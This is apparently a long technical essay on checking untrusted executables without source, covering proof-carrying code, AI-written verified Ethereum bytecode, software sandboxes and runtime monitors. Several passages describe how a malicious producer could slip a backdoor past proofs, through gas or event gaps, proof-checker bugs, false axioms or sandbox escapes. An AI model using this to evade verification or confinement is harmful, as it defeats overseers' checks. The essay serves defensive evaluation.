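An executable that matches a reference program has the same mistakes as that program. An evaluator can instead ask the producer to find a proof that the machine code meets the specification. The evaluator then only has to check the proof.

### Code that arrives with a proof

The evaluator publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and what must be true when it starts and finishes. The producer delivers machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. Necula and Lee called this arrangement proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), and Necula worked out the theory in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

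A formula called the verification condition links the proof to the code. The evaluator calculates it from the delivered instructions, working backwards from the last one. For `may_withdraw` and the bank's rule that only amounts from 1 to 500 are allowed, the calculation goes like this:

1. At `ret`, the result must be 1 if the amount is between 1 and 500, and 0 otherwise.
2. `setl` makes the result 1 exactly when the comparison before it found "less than", and that comparison was with 501.
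3. `xor` has already cleared the rest of the register, so nothing left over from earlier can affect the result.

This leaves one claim to prove:

for every signed 32-bit amount: amount < 501 if and only if 1 ≤ amount ≤ 500.

The claim is false for −100, so no producer can prove it, and the evaluator rejects the twelve bytes. Another producer might deliver code that subtracts 1 from the amount, treats the result as an unsigned number, and tests whether it is below 500. Amounts from 1 to 500 become 0 to 499, while −100 becomes 4,294,967,195. The claim is true of this code and has a short proof. The evaluator doesn't need to understand the trick or know whether a compiler, a model or a person thought of it.

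For a loop, the producer also has to supply a relation that stays true on every pass. The checker confirms that it does.

The code does not need a signature. If somebody alters it in transit, the verification condition changes and the old proof normally fails. If the proof still works, the altered code also obeys the policy. The evaluator has to trust the policy, the program that calculates the condition and the proof checker. Necula notes that the rules for checking proofs are simple enough to program in a couple of pages.

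The first application was packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel and select network packets. Necula and Lee wrote their filters by hand in machine instructions. These ran about ten times as fast as the interpreted filters then in use. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

### Why it stayed rare

Finding the proofs was the hard part. Lee (1996) reports that the team's prover took 5 to 10 seconds per packet filter when it needed no help. When it couldn't complete a proof, a programmer had to add new facts about arithmetic. Necula doubted that this approach would work for programs of realistic size, and suggested that compilers produce the proof along with the code.

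Researchers built such compilers, and one for Java could certify even very large programs. But the proofs covered only type safety, meaning that the program never misuses data, for example by treating a number as an address. A type-safe program can still approve every withdrawal from one secret account. In the 2005 talk *Open Problems with Certifying Compilation*, Morrisett named two obstacles. Most of the code that needed to be trustworthy was in C or C++, which are not type-safe, and users needed policies that went well beyond type safety.

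Language models can now do much of the work of finding proofs, and nobody has to trust them because a proof checker verifies the result. Clumsiness also does less harm in a proof, which only has to pass the checker, than in a program, where it may slow every run. Progress has been fast. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) found that models did well on small proofs and worse as proofs got longer, but by October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was completing proof developments of nearly 200,000 lines.

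Linux may be the first widely used system to return to the idea of asking for a proof that a program is safe. It lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel. A verifier in the kernel has to establish on its own that each program is safe, and it rejects any program for which it can't, including many harmless ones. Sun's *bpf* (2025), a set of proposed changes to Linux, would have the kernel request a proof when the verifier can't establish that a program is safe.

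In Sun's example, a program shifts a random 32-bit number until only copies of its first bit remain, which gives 0 or −1. The bitwise AND of that result and −134 is either 0 or −134. The program then runs a faulty instruction only if the value is −136. The verifier tracks rough ranges of values, so it can't rule out −136. Under Sun's proposal, the verifier sends the question to a solver outside the kernel, which returns a 715-step proof that the instruction is unreachable.

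Such a solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel relies only on a checker of about 5,000 lines. With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The largest proofs were 8.4 megabytes and took about three seconds to check.

Other proposals move more of the work out of the kernel. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, has programmers annotate their source, and a special compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode for a small checker to use. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes an early prototype in which the producer supplies every loop relation. Fink's main open problem is the policy, which has to cover every kernel function that a program may call and change whenever the kernel does.

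### Adding two numbers in 30 instructions

These eBPF policies only keep a program from damaging the kernel. Some Ethereum developers want to prove that machine code computes the right answer, and to write it without a compiler. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has also supported this approach. In Yoichi Hirai's project evm-asm, AI agents write instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, and prove them correct in Lean. The finished program is meant to recheck blocks of Ethereum transactions inside a virtual machine that issues cryptographic evidence of each run. That evidence shows that the machine code ran as written, but it would not show whether a compiler had translated the source correctly.

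zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* presents the project's code for adding two numbers. Ethereum's numbers have 256 bits and a RISC-V register holds 64, so the code adds them in four parts and carries between parts, as people do with decimal digits. This is the second part, in standard notation:

```
ld    x7, 8(x12)      ; load the second part of a
ld    x6, 40(x12)     ; load the second part of b
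add   x7, x7, x6      ; add them
sltu  x11, x7, x6     ; 1 if that sum was too big for 64 bits
add   x7, x7, x5      ; add the carry from the first part
sltu  x6, x7, x5      ; 1 if that sum was too big
or    x5, x11, x6     ; carry for the third part
sd    x7, 40(x12)     ; store the result over b
```

The `sltu` instructions detect a carry by testing whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers added. The same test works for decimal digits, where 7 + 5 gives 2 and a carry, and 2 is less than 5. The two additions can't both overflow, because if the first does, its result is always small enough to add 1 without overflowing again. An `or` can therefore combine the two carries.

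The first part needs five instructions because there is no earlier carry. The other three need eight each, and a final instruction adjusts an address, for a total of 30 instructions, or 120 bytes.

The precondition is that register `x12` contains an address, that the 32 bytes starting there hold a number a, and that the next 32 bytes hold a number b. The four registers the code uses for calculations may contain anything. The postcondition is that the code has replaced b with a + b, left a unchanged, and moved the address in `x12` forward by 32 bytes. This removes one number from Ethereum's stack and leaves the sum on top.

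The developers write these conditions in separation logic, where a proof about the listed registers and memory also guarantees that the code leaves all other memory unchanged. Specifications therefore don't need a separate clause forbidding other changes. Newer specifications in the project also limit the number of steps, to 17 for the bitwise AND of two 256-bit numbers. Nobody has to read the proof for addition, which is about 20 lines long.

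zkSecurity gives several reasons for avoiding compilers. Code from CompCert, the verified C compiler, runs 10% to 20% slower than GCC's optimised code, and speed is essential here because the cryptographic evidence is expensive to produce. Rust has no finished definition apart from what its compiler does. Most of the effort in verifying C goes into showing that the program never does anything the language leaves undefined. Machine instructions have only registers and memory to reason about.

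The project is still far from its goal. Its developers' own description, *evm.asm*, warns readers not to use the code for anything of value. Large parts, such as the code that decodes transactions, have tests but no proofs. The developers are also reconsidering the whole approach and may return to a compiler, because Pancake, a language with a verified compiler, looks promising.

### A contract that never owes more than it holds

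Another experiment produced a complete program. For *evm-smith* (2026), a developer asked Claude to write a small Ethereum contract directly in bytecode and to prove in Lean that it stays solvent. Users deposit Ether, Ethereum's currency, and can withdraw it later. The contract takes up 86 bytes. The property fits on one line:

sum of all users' recorded balances ≤ Ether held by the contract.

This is harder to prove than it looks, because a withdrawal sends Ether to an address that may run a program, and that program can call the contract again before the first withdrawal has finished. If a contract pays before updating its records, an attacker with a balance of 1 can withdraw 1 repeatedly. Claude's contract reduces the balance before it sends the Ether. The proof covers every possible caller and any number of nested calls.

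The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The 86 bytes are the code actually installed at the contract's address.
2. No instruction during the transaction deletes the contract. Ethereum's current rules already prevent this.
3. The contract still has its code once Ethereum has transferred any payment and is about to run it.
4. The contract is also solvent at that moment.
5. Paying out a withdrawal never pushes the recipient's balance past the largest number that Ethereum can store.

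The fourth assumption needs scrutiny because it assumes the property at issue, though only at the moment just before the contract's code starts. The proof also uses two axioms. One is that Ethereum's built-in contracts don't alter other accounts, which the developer thinks is provable. The other is that no new contract ever receives the same address, which depends on the strength of Ethereum's hash function.

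Claude wrote the code and tests in one attempt, but the proof took 30 to 50 sessions, and Claude gave up many times. About 6,800 lines of the proof are specific to this contract, roughly 80 for each byte of code. Another 12,500 lines are about Ethereum in general, and later proofs can reuse them.

*evm-smith* says solvency means that every user can always withdraw their full balance, but its theorem is weaker. The theorem would also hold for a contract that refused every withdrawal, or for one with a backdoor that moved everybody's balance to a single account, because the total would stay the same. The developer ruled out such behavior by reading the instructions, which is practical for an 86-byte contract.

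In a follow-up, *Provably safe EVM optimizations that compilers won't do*, Claude shortened the contract to 77 bytes and then to 74. The first step replaced nine two-byte instructions that produced zero with a newer one-byte instruction. The second made the contract look up the caller's address twice instead of keeping a copy. Claude proved each version equivalent to the original, so the solvency theorem held for both without having to be proved again.

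### Thirty-five real contracts

EquiVM, which Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou first published in July 2026, applies the idea to contracts that people already use. Its specification language, Stele, resembles Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, but isn't tied to any compiler. Numbers in Stele have no size limit, so whoever writes a specification has to state where a calculation may overflow.

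Lean checks a refinement theorem for each contract. For any input and starting state, the bytecode must either run out of gas (the prepaid budget that every instruction draws on) or behave as the specification allows. In the second case, the returned data, the stored data and all balances must agree with the specification. The theorem treats any other contract being called as arbitrary bytecode, so the result holds even if that contract is malicious.

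Agents have verified 35 contracts this way without changing their source or bytecode. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou recorded the effort behind nine of these proofs in detail in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra wrote all nine.

| Contract | Bytecode | Human prompts | Proof time | Time for Lean to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester (example contract) | 3,865 bytes | 2 | 6 hours | 4 minutes |
| LlamaLend Vault (lending) | 8,635 bytes | 1 | 9 hours | 7 minutes |
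| Safe (wallet) | 11,874 bytes | 2 | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| Morpho Blue (lending) | 15,623 bytes | 1 | 14 hours | 16 minutes |
| EAS (registry) | 17,208 bytes | 2 | 22 hours | 16 minutes |
| Comet (lending) | 18,599 bytes | 6 | 26 hours | 33 minutes |
| MetaMorpho (lending) | 19,708 bytes | 5 | 35 hours | 15 minutes |
| Uniswap v3 pool (exchange) | 22,142 bytes | 1 | 30 hours | 46 minutes |
| Uniswap v4 pool manager (exchange) | 24,009 bytes | 1 | 27 hours | 21 minutes |

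Four of the proofs needed only the initial prompt, and the rest needed a few answers, approvals or restarts. The code contains 48 loops, including nested ones, which the seL4 tool couldn't handle. All of this ran within one billing month on two $200-a-month subscriptions. Checking is still far slower than the milliseconds it took in 1996, but an Ethereum contract's code can't change once it is deployed, so it only needs to be checked once.

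Proofs can also be repaired quickly after small changes to a program. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou took the Safe wallet back to an earlier version and then forward again, one change at a time. Each of the four repairs took between 39 minutes and 1 hour 41 minutes, compared with 18 hours for the original proof. Most of the altered lines only recorded that instructions had moved to new addresses. Repairing the proof after an adjustment to the compiler's optimiser took 28 minutes. Repairing it after a switch to the compiler's other method of generating code took 11 hours and 14 prompts, because nearly all the bytecode was different. A model that rewrites the whole program for every release would probably cause the same problem, so an evaluator could ask it to change as little machine code as possible.

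### What the theorem ignores

EquiVM's theorem doesn't cover gas, events or the data a failed call returns, and a malicious producer could exploit each of these gaps. Events are records that other software reads to follow what a contract does. A contract could emit an event for a payment that never took place and still match its specification. A failed call could also return a misleading explanation.

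The gas exception matters more. A run that exhausts its gas has no effect except the cost, so the theorem accepts it whatever the specification requires. A contract could therefore satisfy the theorem and still trap one particular user's money by looping until the gas ran out whenever that user tried to withdraw. To rule this out, an evaluator would need a separate proof that each function finishes within a stated amount of gas, which Stele can't yet express. The step limits in evm-asm are one way to state such a bound.

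EquiVM's specifications came from source code, which raises another question for executables that have none. For contracts written in Solidity, a program translated the source code into a draft with gaps. An agent then completed each specification, ran thousands of random tests against the bytecode and compared the two function by function. This took one to five hours per contract for the seven that Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou timed. For two contracts, the comparison exposed a known compiler bug that the random tests had missed. The bug could leave old data behind when a contract replaced a stored list. The team recompiled both contracts with a corrected compiler.

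EquiVM removes the need to trust the compiler, but somebody still has to read about as much as before. The nine specifications total 9,131 lines, slightly more than the 8,229 lines of corresponding source code. If a contract had no source code, a model would have to draft the specification from the bytecode or from a description of the contract's purpose.

A specification drafted from the bytecode might copy a backdoor, but the proof would fail if the draft left out a backdoor that changed balances, stored data or results. Someone reading a proven specification might therefore find it. For Ethereum contracts, this would give evaluators readable code with a proof that it covers what the executable does, which decompilers rarely offer.

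The evaluator can also ask for short theorems proved from the specification. For a simple token contract, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved from the specification that the recorded total supply always equals the sum of all balances. By the refinement theorem, this also holds for the bytecode. Someone who cares only about that property can read its one-line statement and the assumptions, and skip the specification.

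### The trusted base, and how it has failed

These theorems apply to a running program only if the formal model of the machine, the proof checker, the assumptions and the specification are all correct.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in three verified systems that spread work over several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or other software, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The team found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. They then built a testing tool for the unproved parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

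A proof about an executable relies on a model of the machine, and that model can be wrong. The proofs of Safe and Attester stopped within three hours because of a bug in EquiVM's model of Ethereum. When a program read 264 bytes or more from memory, the model returned nothing. The agents noticed because the specification still had the full data. If the specification had contained the same error, Lean could have accepted a theorem that was false of the real Ethereum. AI also wrote evm-asm's descriptions of the RISC-V instructions, and according to the project's warning, nobody had validated them. The developers have since begun to prove that these descriptions agree with the official RISC-V model.

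**The proof checker.** Lean's kernel, which does the final check of each proof, is small. But EquiVM's proofs contain calculations on long byte strings that overflow the kernel's call stack. Lean compiles these calculations, runs them outside the kernel and accepts the answers, which adds its compiler to the trusted base. Automatic solvers are much larger than such kernels, and Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou mention one that gave a wrong answer during tests of Dynamo, a tool for checking compiled C code. A malicious producer can search for such a bug, which an honest one is unlikely to hit by chance. The evaluator should keep the checker up to date and have it list every axiom behind a theorem, since a producer could also add a false axiom.

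A proof can miss a bug if one of its assumptions is false, as an example in the *evm-smith* follow-up shows. Token contracts usually hash a user's address to find where in storage to keep the balance. To save gas, Claude used the address itself as the location. But compilers put a contract's other data in the lowest locations, so giving tokens to the user with address 1 overwrote the record of who owned the contract. A random test found this bug on its first run. A proof that the short new piece of code was equivalent to the old one would still have passed, because it assumed that the two storage layouts corresponded.

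Flipping every bit of the address solved the problem by moving the balances to the far end of storage. The developer also changed the framework so that its theorems apply only after someone has proved that no two users share a location and that no balance overwrites the contract's other named data. The equivalence proofs still cover only fragments of two to ten instructions, not the whole token contract.

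Assumptions that hold today can also become false later. The theorem for LlamaLend assumes that five stored values are valid addresses, so an evaluator should check what could change them.

A specification can be too weak, as with solvency, or wrong. evm-asm's specification for rechecking blocks is its developers' own translation of Ethereum's rules into Lean. They point out that using it to show agreement with those rules is circular, because no proof that relied on it would reveal a mistake in the translation. They are looking for a specification from someone else.

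An evaluator should therefore also test a proved program, especially where it interacts with unproved code. The tests should run on the real machine, because tests run inside the formal model would inherit any errors in the model.

### Beyond 24 kilobytes

Ethereum limits a contract's code to 24,576 bytes, and the largest contract in the table comes within 567 bytes of that. Ordinary executables can be more than a thousand times as large. The nine contracts total 141,663 bytes and took about 188 hours to prove. At the same rate, a 40-megabyte executable would take

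40,000,000 ÷ 141,663 × 188 hours ≈ 53,000 hours,

or about six years of work for one agent. Its proof would have around 270 million lines, and Lean would need about a month to check them. Many agents and computers could share the work, so the amount of computation alone doesn't rule it out.

But the rate would probably be worse, because Ethereum bytecode is unusually easy to prove things about. A contract runs one instruction at a time, with no other thread changing its memory. Every run must end because its gas is limited. Only the contract's own code can write to its storage, and jumps can land only on marked instructions. A desktop program may use threads, floating-point numbers, shared memory and an operating system that has no complete formal description. The EquiVM contracts also came from compilers, and EquiVM's library has ready-made proofs for the patterns that Solidity's compiler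 produces. *evm-smith* shows that a model can prove things about bytecode it wrote itself, but only for a tiny contract.

The best evidence from larger code is about source programs. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou cite a 2026 report in which three experts used AI agents to verify thousands of lines of systems code and to move a 30,000-line verified memory manager to a newer proof language. The work took a month, and the experts estimated that it would have taken six months by hand. Another AI-assisted proof, about the rules of the programming language Move, came to 39,000 lines and took about 27 working days. Experts guided both projects. Neither project covered the executable or came close to the size of a web browser.

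For very large machine-code programs, the only existing proofs are of simple properties, such as the type-safety proofs from the Java compiler. An evaluator could ask for a proof that the whole program is memory-safe and a full proof only for the part that makes the important decisions, such as approving withdrawals.

The memory-safety proof is necessary unless the proved code runs in a separate process whose memory the rest of the program can't access. On Ethereum, other contracts can't write to a proved contract's storage, but in an ordinary process any faulty or malicious function can overwrite the data that `may_withdraw` relies on, or jump past its check.

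## Confining what has not been proved

The bank can run a proved `may_withdraw` together with unproved code if a barrier keeps the two apart.

The simplest barrier is a separate process or virtual machine, which can run almost any executable unmodified. But crossing it is slow. On a Pixel 7 phone, Yedidia and Garfinkel (2025), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, measured 6.8 microseconds for a switch between processes and 23 nanoseconds for a call into a sandbox that software fault isolation creates within the same process. A separate process or virtual machine therefore suits a program that only exchanges a few files with others, while software fault isolation is better when two parts of a program call each other thousands of times a second.

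### Masking an address

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) introduced the method. *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017) sums up its policy in two rules. The program may read and write only inside its own data region, and it may jump only within its own code region or to a short list of outside addresses in trusted code.

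Suppose the data region runs from 0x12340000 to 0x1234ffff, in hexadecimal. Every address in it begins with 1234, so two instructions can force any address into the region. Here they guard a write to the location 12 bytes after the address in `rdi`:

```
lea  r10d, [rdi+12]      ; calculate the address
and  r10d, 0x0000ffff    ; clear its first four digits
or   r10d, 0x12340000    ; replace them with 1234
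mov  [r10], esi          ; write there
```

If `rdi` contains 0xbeef566c, which is far outside the region, the calculation goes like this:

```
0xbeef566c + 12          = 0xbeef5678
0xbeef5678 & 0x0000ffff  = 0x00005678
0x00005678 | 0x12340000  = 0x12345678
```

Masking redirects the write to 0x12345678, which is inside the region. It leaves addresses already inside the region unchanged, so it doesn't affect a program that follows the rules. A four-byte write to the last address would still run three bytes past the end of the region. Sandboxes therefore leave a gap of unusable memory on each side, and any access to the gap stops the program.

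Tan points out that masking redirects a forbidden write without reporting it. The program then continues with damaged data. Comparing the address with the region's limits is slower but can identify the faulty instruction. An evaluator could use comparisons during testing and masking in production.

Many systems mask only writes, because programs read memory far more often than they write to it. A program could still read a password that belongs to another part of the process, so the evaluator should require masked reads too for an executable that nobody trusts. In Yedidia and Garfinkel's tests on ARM processors, masking reads as well raised the slowdown from 1.6% to 6.9%.

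### Jumps that skip the mask

An attacker could leave the mask in place but bypass it by putting a different address in `r10` and jumping straight to the `mov`. On a PC processor, a jump could also land in the middle of an instruction, where the processor would read the bytes as different instructions.

Native Client, which Google built to run machine code from websites in its Chrome browser, divides the code into chunks of 32 bytes. No instruction may cross from one chunk into the next, and a jump to a computed address can land only at the start of a chunk, so it can't land in the middle of an instruction. An instruction that masks an address must be in the same chunk as the instruction that uses the address, so a computed jump can't skip the mask.

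The four instructions above take up 21 bytes. If they start at 0x10000040, the `mov` is at 0x10000052. A computed jump has its own mask, which clears the last five bits of the destination. A jump to the `mov` therefore has its 0x52 turned into 0x40, so the program lands on `lea` and has to go through the address mask. The disadvantage is that compilers must fill the ends of many chunks with instructions that do nothing. According to Tan, code for 64-bit PC processors grew by about 60%.

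Every instruction on ARM's 64-bit processors is four bytes long, so code for them doesn't need to be divided into chunks. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a system from Stanford, reserves register `x21` for the start of a 4-gigabyte sandbox and `x18` for masked addresses. The instruction `add x18, x21, w1, uxtw` combines the upper half of the sandbox's address with the lower half of the address in `x1`. With a few exceptions, the program may change `x18` only with this instruction and may access memory only through `x18`. Jumping past the instruction is harmless because `x18` always contains an address inside the sandbox.

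### Only the verifier has to be right

Before the program runs, a verifier reads the machine code and rejects it if a mask is missing or a jump could land in the wrong place. It also rejects forbidden instructions, such as those that call the operating system directly.

The evaluator doesn't have to trust whoever inserted the masks. Native Client's first verifier had about 600 lines of C, while the tools that inserted the masks included a compiler, an assembler and a linker. If the compiler, or a model writing machine code directly, leaves out a mask, the verifier rejects the program. As with proof-carrying code, the producer has the harder task, but here the pattern is simple enough to check without a proof.

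The verifier also rejects nearly every ordinary executable, because ordinary compilers don't insert masks. According to LLVM's documentation, almost any existing C or C++ library works with LFI after recompiling, but recompiling requires source code. Without it, the evaluator can ask the producer for a version that follows the pattern, or use a tool that disassembles the executable and adds the masks. If the verifier accepts the result, disassembly errors can break the program but not the sandbox.

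### The main systems

The table compares seven ways to confine a program. The slowdown for LFI comes from Yedidia and Garfinkel, and the slowdowns for Native Client and WebAssembly come from *Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024).

| System | What it checks | Slowdown | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Client | Machine code, before it runs | 5–7% | A public contest found bugs in the verifier |
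| RockSalt | The same rules, with a proved checker | None beyond Native Client's | Part of the checker is a hand translation that the proof doesn't cover |
| WebAssembly | Bytecode before it runs, memory limits while it runs | 18–67%, depending on the engine | Compiler bugs have allowed escapes |
| VeriWasm | Machine code from one WebAssembly compiler | None beyond WebAssembly's | Caught all 11 known bugs in a test |
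| eBPF | Bytecode, before it enters the Linux kernel | Small, since most checks happen beforehand | Verifier bugs have let users take over the kernel |
| LFI | Machine code, before it runs | About 7% | Early verifiers allowed some unsafe instructions |
| CHERI | Every memory access, in the processor | Depends on the chip | Too little use to judge |

WebAssembly is a bytecode that browsers and cloud services run. *Self-Hosted WebAssembly Runtime for Runtime-Neutral Checkpoint/Restore in Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) describes its two layers of checks. Before running a program, the engine confirms that the program uses data types consistently, and during the run it enforces the program's memory limits. The program can reach files and network connections only through WASI, an interface the host controls. WebAssembly can be much slower than the table suggests. In *TrustMee* (2026), one cryptographic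 check took 3.67 times as long in WebAssembly as in native code.

The eBPF verifier tracks the range of values each register can hold, so it can allow a memory access without a mask if every value in that range is safe. But in 2020, an error in calculating the ranges for 32-bit operations let an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine. Many Linux distributions now let only administrators load eBPF programs.

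CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces plain addresses with capabilities. Each capability contains an address, the range of memory it may reach and the permitted uses. A hidden bit marks it as genuine, and the processor clears that bit if a program tries to forge a capability. A program can narrow a capability but can't widen it. CHERI can also check ordinary memory accesses against a single default capability, which would confine older machine code without masks. Yedidia noted in 2024 that capability hardware was not yet in wide use.

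### How sandboxes have failed

In Google's 2009 contest, Mark Dowd found that Native Client's verifier accepted certain extra bytes in front of short jump instructions. An attacker could have used this to run any code.

In *RockSalt*, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues (2012) replaced Native Client's verifier with one they proved correct against a formal model of 32-bit PC processors. The model omits floating-point instructions. The new verifier checks about a million instructions a second, whereas an earlier proved verifier for ARM needed two and a half hours for a program of 300 instructions. A presentation of RockSalt, *Verified Software Based Fault Isolation*, calls the verifier "(mostly) proven correct" because its developers translated the last 80 lines into C by hand. Google later dropped Native Client from most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly.

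LFI's verifier on ARM is simple enough for a more direct proof, because it checks each instruction separately. Early versions accepted some instructions that changed registers in ways its developers had not expected. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (Sotoudeh and Yedidia, 2025) therefore covers all 4.3 billion possible four-byte instructions. For each one that the verifier accepts, a solver checked that the instruction could not reach outside the sandbox and that the reserved registers stayed valid. The check took about 20 hours on 160 processor cores for each of LFI's two memory layouts, and found no bugs. The PC version has no such proof, because its instructions vary in length and the verifier has to recognise far more combinations.

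WebAssembly engines usually have no verifier for the finished machine code, so a compiler bug can let a program escape the sandbox. On 9 April 2026, the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used engine, fixed 12 security flaws, 11 of which they had found with AI tools in three weeks. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that this is three times the total for all of 2025. Two of the flaws could allow a sandbox escape. One of these was in a compiler component whose translation rules researchers had formally verified, but nobody had updated the proof's model after a later change. When the developers updated the model, verification detected the bug. Julia's *Wasmtime* advisory adds that the engine's default settings already protected users from it.

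VeriWasm checks the machine code after compilation instead. Johnson, Thien and colleagues tested it on 119 real modules and benchmarks in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (2021). It raised no false alarms, and it checked half of the real modules in less than two seconds each. While proving the method sound, they found that early versions had left out several necessary checks. VeriWasm handles only code that the Lucet compiler produces for PC processors, so it could not have caught the flaw in Wasmtime's verified component, which affected only ARM processors.

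Most of these sandboxes also depend on a runtime, the trusted code that opens files and makes connections for the program. The proofs for LFI and VeriWasm assume that the runtime is correct. Suppose a program with two threads tries to open `hours.csv`. If the runtime reads the name from the program's memory to check it, then reads it again to open the file, the second thread could change it to `passwords.txt` between the two reads. The runtime should copy the name first, then check and use the copy.

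**Spectre attacks.** A processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts executing that path early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces can remain in its cache, and a program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. The program may thus learn data it can't read directly. LFI's masks also apply during this early execution, so a sandboxed program can't use its own wrong predictions to read outside its sandbox. The masks don't stop it from training the processor to predict wrongly in the runtime or in another sandbox. Preventing that requires newer processor features or keeping secrets on a different machine.

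Hardware could reduce some of these risks. *Hardware-Assisted Fault Isolation* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a small processor extension that could confine unmodified executables. Yedidia expects protection features in recent Intel and ARM chips to remove most of the slowdown, according to a talk announcement that Karp (2026) forwarded. Evaluators should still ask for measurements. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) found that bugs in the test software explained an earlier report that ARM's memory tagging made WebAssembly up to 1.34 times as fast. Correct measurements showed slowdowns of up to 3.65 times.

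### What a monitor can enforce

A sandbox can also enforce rules about a program's actions. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules are possible for a monitor that watches a program run and stops it before it breaks one. The monitor sees only the steps so far. It can't see the future or what the program would have done with other inputs. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy is a condition on single runs with this property:

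if a run breaks the policy, then at some step i it has already broken it, and no continuation after step i can repair it.

Computer scientists call such conditions safety properties. One example is "never send anything after reading a file", for which Schneider describes a monitor with two states. The monitor starts in "nothing read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. If the program tries to send anything after that, the monitor stops it.

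"Every employee eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because a monitor can never be certain that the program has violated it. However long the program has delayed, it might still make the payment next. A deadline of the 28th turns the rule into a safety property, but stopping a program that misses the deadline doesn't pay the employees, so the bank also needs a backup that can pay them.

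Secrecy is hard to enforce because checking it requires comparing different runs of a program. Suppose a program knows a secret and sends payments to Anna and then to Ben. If a different secret would have put Ben first, the order reveals something about the secret, but this run alone doesn't show that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the program to send anything after it reads the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

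Schneider also shows that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so an evaluator can add rules one at a time.

### A payroll program that stays in its sandbox

A company with 300 employees might run a payroll executable that nobody can read. A sandbox lets it read `hours.csv` and `staff.csv`, write `payments.csv`, and use up to one minute of processor time, but blocks network access. A trusted program then sends the payments to the bank.

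In March, the executable writes a stranger's account number on Anna's line. It has accessed only its own memory and the three permitted files. The number of payments and the total are correct, so even a monitor that checks those would accept the file.

This doesn't require a malicious producer. *WADE* (2026) points out that C and C++ programs keep their memory bugs when compiled to WebAssembly, and that all data in the program's main memory stays writable. Someone who submits a specially crafted timesheet might use such a bug to overwrite Anna's account number without leaving the sandbox.

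The trusted program can catch this substitution by comparing every account number with the company's own records. It can also hold any payment above a set amount until a person approves it. But to check whether €2,840 is the right pay for Anna's hours, it would have to apply the overtime and tax rules itself. It would then be a reference program for payroll, and the company would have little need for the executable.

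### Permissions, checks, logs and release

The evaluator should use the specification's closed list of effects to choose the fewest permissions the program needs, and start with those. The payroll program needs hours and pay rates but not home addresses, so the company should give it a copy of `staff.csv` without the addresses and never give it the bank password.

To verify the confinement, the evaluator next runs the verifier on the exact file that will be deployed and installs current security fixes for the runtime. A small test program can then attempt everything the sandbox should forbid, such as reading another file, opening a connection or using too much memory. This tests the settings as well as the software, which matters because a correct verifier does not help if somebody has accidentally given the program access to the whole disk.

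Logging has to happen outside the sandbox, where the program can't alter the log. The runtime should record every request and its result, including requests it blocks. If a payroll program tries to open a network connection, somebody should investigate even though the sandbox blocked it. The company should also keep each month's inputs and outputs so that it can trace a wrong payment.

Finally, the company should release the executable in stages. For the first month, it can run alongside the existing payroll system without paying anyone, while staff investigate every difference between the two systems' results. It could then pay 20 volunteers, then one department, and eventually everyone. The old system should remain ready throughout, and the company should decide beforehand what would make it switch back.

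A perfect first month is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the program got 1% of payments wrong at random, it would produce 300 correct payments in a row about 5% of the time. Some errors also occur only in certain months, such as the last month of the tax year. A staged release gives little protection against sabotage, because a backdoor can stay inactive until the program pays everyone. The account checks and payment limits therefore have to stay in place after the full release.

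## Deciding whether to require source code before deployment

The payroll company could also have rejected the executable at the start because it came without source code. Several organisations already have rules requiring source code, though most of these rules predate AI coding.

### Rules that already exist

Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* allow Firefox extensions to contain machine-generated code, but the developer must also give Mozilla the source from before any tool processed it, with instructions for reproducing the build. Mozilla rejects or blocks extensions submitted without these. It also forbids obfuscated code, and its reviewers may ask a developer to rewrite source they can't follow.

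Mozilla's *Source code submission* describes how a reviewer rebuilds an extension from source and compares the result with the submitted files. The two must match exactly. Without this check, a malware author could submit harmless source and hide a backdoor in the processed version. The build tools must be open source and run on the reviewer's computer. A commercial AI model used over the internet meets neither condition, so a developer couldn't use one as a build step, but could presumably submit readable JavaScript that it wrote.

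According to Mozilla's *Signing and distributing your add-on*, only automated checks are required before release, and a person may review the code at any time afterwards. Users can therefore install an extension that nobody at Mozilla has read. Rebuilding an extension from source also carries some risk for the reviewer. One participant in the forum thread *Douglas Crockford's JSMin considered by add-on reviewers as not acceptable minification tool* remarked that a reviewer would have good reason to be wary of running a stranger's program just to build an extension.

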